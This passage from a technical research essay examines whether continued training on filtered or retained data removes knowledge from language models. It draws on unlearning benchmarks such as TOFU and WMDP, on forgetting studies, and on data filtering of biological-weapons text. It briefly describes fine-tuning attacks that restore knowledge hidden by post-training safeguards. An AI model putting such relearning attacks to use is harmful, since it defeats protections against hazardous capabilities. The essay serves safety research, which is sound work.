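which is positive unless both gradients are zero. If a developer now drops the forgetting term and continues on retained data, the first step lowers the forget loss by about ηλ‖g_R‖². Real runs usually stop before training settles, so this describes a tendency.

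### Whether the effect carries over to the original model

These gradients are computed at the unlearned weights, but the baseline starts from the original weights. In the example, both gradients are zero at (2, 3), so training on the retained example does not strengthen the forgotten answer there. The relearning results therefore do not prove that fine-tuning on retained data reinforces target knowledge in a model that still has it.

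A limit on accidental forgetting does carry over. If the baseline's training disturbs the original weights, for example because the learning rate is high, the retained example reverses any shift in the first weight. Only a change to the second weight lasts, and the retained example never pushes that weight in either direction. To the extent that a network stores target knowledge in weights that the retained data also uses, continued training on retained data protects that knowledge.

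Siddiqui and colleagues ran one comparison that avoids most of the difference in starting weights. They fine-tuned the original network on the retain set with a weight decay of 0.001, then continued training on the same images with no decay. Fine-tuning without weight decay had failed to unlearn the forget set at all. The table gives accuracy after each stage.

| Epochs with decay | Forget set, after decay | Test set, after decay | Forget set, after 10 more epochs without decay | Test set, after 10 more epochs without decay |
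|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00% | 93.79% | 99.99% | 93.71% |
| 10 | 94.50% | 92.52% | 99.28% | 93.37% |
| 30 | 77.75% | 91.68% | 93.63% | 93.22% |
| 50 | 60.00% | 90.25% | 82.16% | 93.08% |
| 100 | 41.75% | 88.23% | 66.14% | 92.80% |

Both stages used only retained images and the same initial learning rate. The network slowly forgot the airplanes with decay, but recovered much of its accuracy on them without it. So the decay caused the forgetting, and training on the retained images counteracted it. Some of the recovery reflects a general improvement in the network, since test accuracy also rose, but after 100 epochs the forget-set accuracy had risen by 24 points and the test accuracy by less than 5. The forgetting that lasted was also slow to achieve, as each unlearning run of 100 epochs took about 2.5 hours, compared with 3 hours for the original training.

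The weight decay was much stronger than in the TOFU runs, probably because Siddiqui and colleagues used standard Adam. Unlike AdamW, Adam adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling the gradient, so a weight with almost no other gradient moves towards zero by nearly the full learning rate at each step. At a constant learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, that could add up to 0.39 over 100 epochs, or about 38,700 steps. For comparison, they found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then training for one epoch on the retain set, cut accuracy on the forgotten airplanes to 43.5%.

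Their measurements also suggest that the starting weights differ less than the objection implies. The methods most vulnerable to relearning had moved the weights only a short distance from the original. For SCRUB, accuracy stayed high all along a straight line between the original and unlearned weights, whereas it dropped sharply partway along the line to the retrained network. Methods designed to push the weights further away resisted relearning better but lost some test accuracy, and the best of them lost its resistance on a larger network with the same settings.

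When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the network on test images it had never trained on instead of the retain set, it recovered somewhat less accuracy on the forgotten images. Part of the recovery therefore seems to come from restoring the network's original fit to the retained images, which it had first learned together with the forgotten ones.

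## What the baseline shows about continuing training on filtered text

Filtered continuation, the cheap alternative to pretraining a new model on filtered text, has the same parts as retain-only fine-tuning on a benchmark.

| On a benchmark | In filtered continuation |
|---|---|
| Original model | An existing checkpoint (saved copy of the weights), pretrained on unfiltered text |
| Forget set | All the pretraining text about the topic, which nobody has listed |
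| Retain set | More pretraining text, minus whatever a filter flags as being about the topic |
| Retrained model | A model pretrained on filtered text from the first step |

A brief search found no paper that tests continued training on filtered text. The closest evidence comes from the benchmarks and is discouraging, since the baseline rarely removed much except from models that had only just memorised a text. But continued pretraining differs from a benchmark run in several ways that could make it remove more or less.

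### New text and longer runs

Continued training on filtered text mostly uses text the model has never seen. As when WikiText is the retained data for WMDP, the loss on this text stays well above zero and the weights keep changing. The proof that fine-tuning on retained data leaves the model unchanged therefore does not apply, because it assumes the model fits that data perfectly.

The baseline also trains on far less text than pretraining does. Lu and colleagues' baseline on TOFU took 225 steps, and a typical WMDP run trains on at most a million tokens, while the last stage of pretraining alone can use 50 billion tokens. An effect too small to measure after a million tokens could be large after 50 billion if it accumulates.

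Other differences help the target knowledge survive. Pretraining repeats a fact many times in many wordings, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and filters miss some of the text they should remove. Experiments on long training runs give some idea of how much each difference matters.

### How long a model keeps traces of single examples

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of models, one with a small set of planted examples in its data and one without. They then continued training both on the ordinary data alone, which for the first model amounts to retain-only fine-tuning. At intervals, they ran an attack to detect the planted examples. They count an example as forgotten after k steps if the attack then succeeds no more often than a chosen rate α.

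For photographs the attack was membership inference. For speech and text they planted invented secrets, called canaries, and measured exposure, the score that Warnecke and colleagues used for the telephone number:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

A secret's rank is its position when all possible secrets are sorted from most to least likely by the model's loss. At an exposure of 14, the true secret ranks in the top 1 in 16,000. At an exposure of 2 it ranks in the top quarter, and at an exposure of 1 it ranks in the middle, as it would if the model were guessing.

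| Model and data | Planted examples | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 10 repeats, at epoch 50 | very high attack precision | about 65% after 10 epochs (roughly 50,000 steps) |
| Speech recogniser, LibriSpeech | 20 repeats, none after step 50,000 | exposure 14.0 | 5.6 after 10,000 steps, about 2 after 50,000 |
| Language model with 110 million weights, C4 web text | 1 to 100 repeats | exposure about 2 | about 1 within 10,000 steps |

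The fading of traces initially seems encouraging for continued training on filtered text. Jagielski and colleagues contrast their results with those of Graves and colleagues, who had found continued training too slow to replace unlearning, but only on small datasets.

The language-model row is the most relevant but the least informative, because an exposure of 2 means that the model had barely learned the canaries to begin with. The model is also tiny by current standards. The canaries were random tokens that nothing else in the training data supports, whereas a fact about a virus is supported by textbooks, reviews and related facts. The attack also tests whether one particular example was in the training data. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a model can lose all trace of an example and still do well on others of its kind, because it has learned the general pattern.

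Repetition greatly slowed forgetting. On ImageNet, an example repeated ten times was easier for the attack to detect after 20,000 steps than an example shown once was after 200 steps. Hard examples, which a fully trained model gets wrong if they were left out of its training data, were also forgotten more slowly than easy ones.

In the ImageNet runs, the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten at epoch 60, and examples planted just before the drop lasted much longer than those planted just after. The reason can be seen in a model that estimates a single average, where each step moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the current example. The example starts with a weight of η, and each later step multiplies that weight by 1 − η, which leaves η(1 − η)ᵏ after k steps. If η stays at 0.1, the weight after 50 steps is 0.0005, but if η falls to 0.01 right after the example, it is 0.06,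 more than a hundred times as large. A developer who continues pretraining at the low final rate would therefore overwrite little of what the model learned at higher rates. Raising the rate again would speed up the overwriting, but would risk the general damage seen in the aggressive runs on image classifiers.

For the same averaging model, Jagielski and colleagues bound how far apart two runs can be if they differ only in their first example (v in one, −v in the other) and then train on random data. After k steps, the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most

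(2α/k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the covariance of the data and α is here the order of the divergence. The bound shrinks with every step and is larger for unusual examples.

This result depends on the randomness of the later data, which hides the early example's effect without cancelling it. An attacker who knew the exact order of the training batches could repeat the whole run with and without the example, and in a test on a small classifier this attack was still 97% accurate 95 epochs later. Some models never forget. If k-means, which sorts points into groups, has to fit three natural clusters into two groups, one outlier can determine which clusters it merges, and more data does not undo the merge.

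### Which examples fade first

A model forgets some of its training data faster than the rest. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network went from classifying a training example correctly to getting it wrong. They found that some examples flipped frequently and others never did, and that the ones that never flipped tended to be the same across network designs.

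A later experiment by Maini and others (2022) is closer to the baseline. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), they trained classifiers to fit one part of the data perfectly, continued training on a second part, and recorded when each example from the first part was forgotten. Mislabelled or otherwise noisy examples were forgotten quickly, while examples that were atypical but not noisy were forgotten slowly.

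An obscure but true fact about a pathogen probably resembles the atypical examples more than the noisy ones, because it is connected to other things the model has learned, while a random birthday or an invented author is not. This may partly explain why Deeb and Roger could remove birthdays but not the years of real events, though applying results from classifiers to facts in a language model is a guess.

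### Facts over billions of tokens

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, ran an experiment close to continued training on filtered text. They trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, on about 13 billion tokens from the Pile and then on about 49 billion tokens from SlimPajama, both general text collections. They tested it on Pile passages about entities that appear less often in SlimPajama, so the second stage of training reduced the model's exposure to these entities but did not end it.

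Perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, showed no forgetting. It kept improving on the Pile while the model trained on SlimPajama. Liao and colleagues suspected that common words dominate the average, so they added two stricter tests:

- M_in gives the model 32 tokens that end with the entity and counts how many of the next 32 tokens it reproduces.
- M_ex gives it the 32 tokens before the entity and checks whether the entity's name appears in what it writes next.

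Both scores fell markedly at the switch and recovered only slowly. A general benchmark can therefore stay flat, or even improve, while specific facts fade. This is encouraging for filtered continuation, but a second experiment makes it harder to interpret. In that experiment, a model trained intensively on selected passages and then resumed pretraining on the same mix of text as before. Its recall of the passages also dropped sharply, even without filtering. Some of the fading after any switch is therefore the loss of what the model learned most recently.

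The models were also so weak that they had little knowledge to lose. In a run on the two collections mixed together, the final model named the missing entity in 0.53% of cases. Training directly on the test passages raised this to only 1.45%.

*Revisiting the Past* ran a shorter continuation with invented facts as the material to forget. It trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on all the TOFU authors, then for two epochs on a C4 sample of about 20 million tokens. The reference model learned only the retained authors before the same C4 training. The table compares the model before and after C4 on the task of forgetting 20 authors. GPT-4o judged which answers were still true. Extraction strength is higher when the model needs less of the answer to complete the rest exactly.

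| Forgotten authors | Before C4 | After C4 | Reference | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers no longer judged true | 5% | 48% | 83% | 55% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 80% |
| Extraction strength | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 85% |
| Forget quality (p-value) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | about 20%, as distance D |

This is much more forgetting than Lu and colleagues' baseline produced, and C4 contains none of TOFU's retained facts, which could have helped the model keep the forgotten ones. The measures again disagree. The model lost exact wording first, while the truth ratio, which is used to calculate forget quality, changed least. The forget quality test still easily distinguishes the model from the reference.

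The forgetting was also not selective. C4 mentions neither the forgotten nor the retained authors, and accuracy on the retained authors fell from 98% to about 66%. Model utility, measured on real authors and world facts, rose from 0.52 to 0.55. So training on 20 million tokens of ordinary text removed much of what the model had learned in a short fine-tuning run but left its pretraining knowledge intact. The intact pretraining knowledge is the relevant result for a developer who wants to remove a topic learned in pretraining, and it agrees with the evidence from WMDP. However, this training run was thousands of times shorter than a serious attempt would be.

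### Text that the filter misses

A model can learn from very little text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites GPT-2, which learned basic French from scattered phrases in otherwise English documents. Text that slips past the filter can restore a checkpoint's existing knowledge of a topic more easily than it can teach that topic to a model pretrained from scratch.

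Liao and colleagues tested replay, in which a model occasionally trains again on old passages. When they returned to the same passages every 1,000 steps, recall fell after each session, but over time both its high and low points rose. A lighter scheme, which spent 1% of the steps on randomly chosen old passages, raised recall of entities only from 0.527% to 0.550%. Text about one topic that the filter misses is closer to the first scheme, because it keeps repeating the same facts.

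Filtering errors can also be systematic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biological-weapons topics and noticed that nearly all their labelled examples were scientific papers, although the same knowledge also appears in lecture transcripts, news reports and exam questions. To help their classifier recognise these, they had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles. If a filter misses one kind of document, continued training on its output would keep exposing the model to the topic in that form.

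### Models that never saw the topic

O'Brien and colleagues provide the best available evidence about the retrained model. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing, a final stage that raises the learning rate again and uses more instructive and specialised text. The first stage of their filter is a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model extracted from the WMDP biology papers. The strict version removes every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the looser version, a classifier reviews the flagged documents and keeps those it judges harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

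The evaluation uses two subsets of WMDP's biology questions. The first is multiple-choice and excludes questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second uses a cloze format, which compares the probability of each answer without ever showing the model the options together. Chance accuracy is 25% on both.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple-choice | Cloze | MMLU |
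|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

These results supply the reference that WMDP studies lack. Models that saw almost none of the hazardous material still scored 34% to 37% on the multiple-choice questions. After correction for guessing, that is about half of the unfiltered model's apparent knowledge. The remaining performance may come from ordinary biology or from tricks for choosing among options. On the cloze questions, the filtered models scored at or near chance. The 25% target that many unlearning papers adopt is therefore too strict for multiple-choice questions and about right for cloze questions.

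The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and report that they resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier work had undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned on WikiText, which contains nothing about the topic. Models with Circuit Breakers quickly regained the knowledge, another case of relearning from harmless data, while the filtered models' scores did not change because they had no knowledge to restore. The same run on the unfiltered model would be the retain-only baseline on WMDP that other papers leave out, but they discuss the results only for the filtered and circuit-broken models.

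If a prompt includes a passage with the answer, the filtered models can use it. This limit would also apply to a model that continued training on filtered text.

Rathi and Radford filtered medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and tried to keep biology. Their filter works on single tokens instead of whole documents. It ignores the loss on medical tokens and, in one version, also replaces them with a placeholder so that the model never reads them. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model would need 7,000 times less compute to predict medical text as badly as the largest token-filtered model, and about 30 times less to match the largest document-filtered model. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. The filtered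 models were also ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with scale. Continued training on filtered text would therefore have to remove more knowledge of the topic from a larger unfiltered checkpoint to match a model of the same size trained on filtered text from the start.

### The arm that nobody has run

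O'Brien and colleagues filter the data for both pretraining and annealing in all four of their filtered combinations, so none of the models they list went from unfiltered pretraining to filtered annealing. Rathi and Radford train each model in their scaling comparison from scratch. Both studies therefore measure the effect of filtering from the first token, but not of filtering that starts late in training.

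The missing experiment would take fairly little compute, and two of the three models needed for comparison already exist. O'Brien and colleagues released a checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens of unfiltered text, along with their filtering code. Someone could apply the filter to the annealing text and continue training from that checkpoint for the remaining 50 billion tokens, about 9% of the full run.

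| Model | First 500 billion tokens | Last 50 billion tokens | Exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unfiltered | unfiltered | yes |
| B | unfiltered | filtered | no |
| C | filtered | filtered | yes |

A − B is the effect of filtering only the continuation, and A − C is the effect of filtering all the training text. The ratio (A − B)/(A − C) is the share of the full effect achieved by filtering only the continuation.

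If B scored the same as the unfiltered checkpoint did before annealing, that would show only that the knowledge survived 50 billion tokens without the topic. Filtering can still work, as C shows. Even the late filter might have had an effect. If A had improved by five points over the same tokens, the filter would have prevented the model from learning more, which is useful to a developer who plans a long continuation.

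A falling score is also hard to interpret without model A. The experiments by Liao and colleagues show that a model's recall of some facts can drop after its training data changes, and even when the data stays the same, so B's score could fall for reasons unrelated to the filter. Model A has to continue training for the same number of tokens as B, with the same learning-rate schedule and, as far as possible, the same documents apart from the removed ones. Questions on equally specialised subjects that the filter did not touch would show whether B had lost the target knowledge in particular.

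The effect is small enough to be hard to measure. Under the strict version of the filter, A and C differ by 7.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. With 868 questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.3 points, or somewhat less because both answer the same questions. Model B would need to show roughly 60% of the full effect to differ clearly from A. On the cloze questions, the full effect is 11.9 points and the standard error is about 2, so a third of the effect would be visible. Larger models would widen the gap between A and C because they learn more of the topic.

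Scores alone would also miss hidden knowledge, which a fine-tuning attack on B could reveal. If a few hundred steps on harmless text or on topic papers restored B's score to A's level, the continued training would have suppressed the knowledge, as Circuit Breakers did. If B's score stayed low for thousands of steps, like C's, the training would have removed the knowledge.

One measurement at the end of the run is also not enough. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses an attacker could extract from language models during training. The models kept forgetting some addresses and memorising others, and much of the memorisation appeared only some time after the model had trained on the address. Measuring the score at several checkpoints during continued training would show whether a drop lasts.

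### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

A developer can reduce how much a model must unlearn by starting from a checkpoint trained on less data about the topic. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) uses this idea in an unlearning method that saves the weights K steps before the end of training. After a deletion request, the method returns to that checkpoint, trains on the retained data, and adds noise to obtain a formal guarantee. It works for non-convex losses. If nobody saved a checkpoint, the method reconstructs one by reversing the gradient steps, repeatedly solving θ = x − η∇f(x) for the earlier weights x given the later weights θ.

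The compute required grows with the amount of retained data and with how far back the checkpoint is. *Revisiting the Past* avoids this by training the older checkpoint on the forget set instead and subtracting the resulting change from the final model. It otherwise works like the task-vector method on MUSE. The paper tested this on OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before it learned the TOFU authors, using checkpoints from 500 billion to 3,859 billion tokens. Checkpoints within a few hundred billion tokens of the end worked about as well as the last one. The oldest did worse, with 64% accuracy on retained authors compared with 82% for the last.

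A related test shows why the checkpoint has to predate the forget set. In the experiment with C4, subtracting a change measured on a model that had not yet learned any TOFU authors gave a forget quality of 0.42 or 0.70, depending on the checkpoint. When the change was measured on the model that had just learned them, forget quality was 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The paper's explanation is that training a model on data it already knows gives a poor estimate of how that data changed it.

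The authors in these experiments were invented and introduced last in training, so every pretraining checkpoint predated them. Most topics that a developer would want to filter appear throughout pretraining because developers shuffle the text. A checkpoint halfway through has been trained on about half of the biology papers, and even an early one has been trained on some. Developers can start from a checkpoint that predates the topic only for news events, recently published books and material introduced at a late training stage. A study of continued training on filtered text could use one of these cases, for example by filtering a topic that appears mainly in the annealing text.

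For a topic spread through the whole corpus, the study can vary the point in training at which it switches to filtered text. Most of the checkpoints released with *Deep Ignorance* come with intermediate versions, so the study could continue on filtered text from 500, 250 and 100 billion tokens, each time up to the same total of 550 billion. A model trained on filtered text from the start already exists, so no run from zero is needed. The three runs would take about 9%, 55% and 82% of the compute of a full training run. If the score dropped smoothly as the starting point moved back, a developer could see how much of the knowledge a given amount of compute removes. If the score stayed near A's level until the earliest starting points, that would mean even modest exposure to the topic leaves knowledge that later filtered text does not remove.
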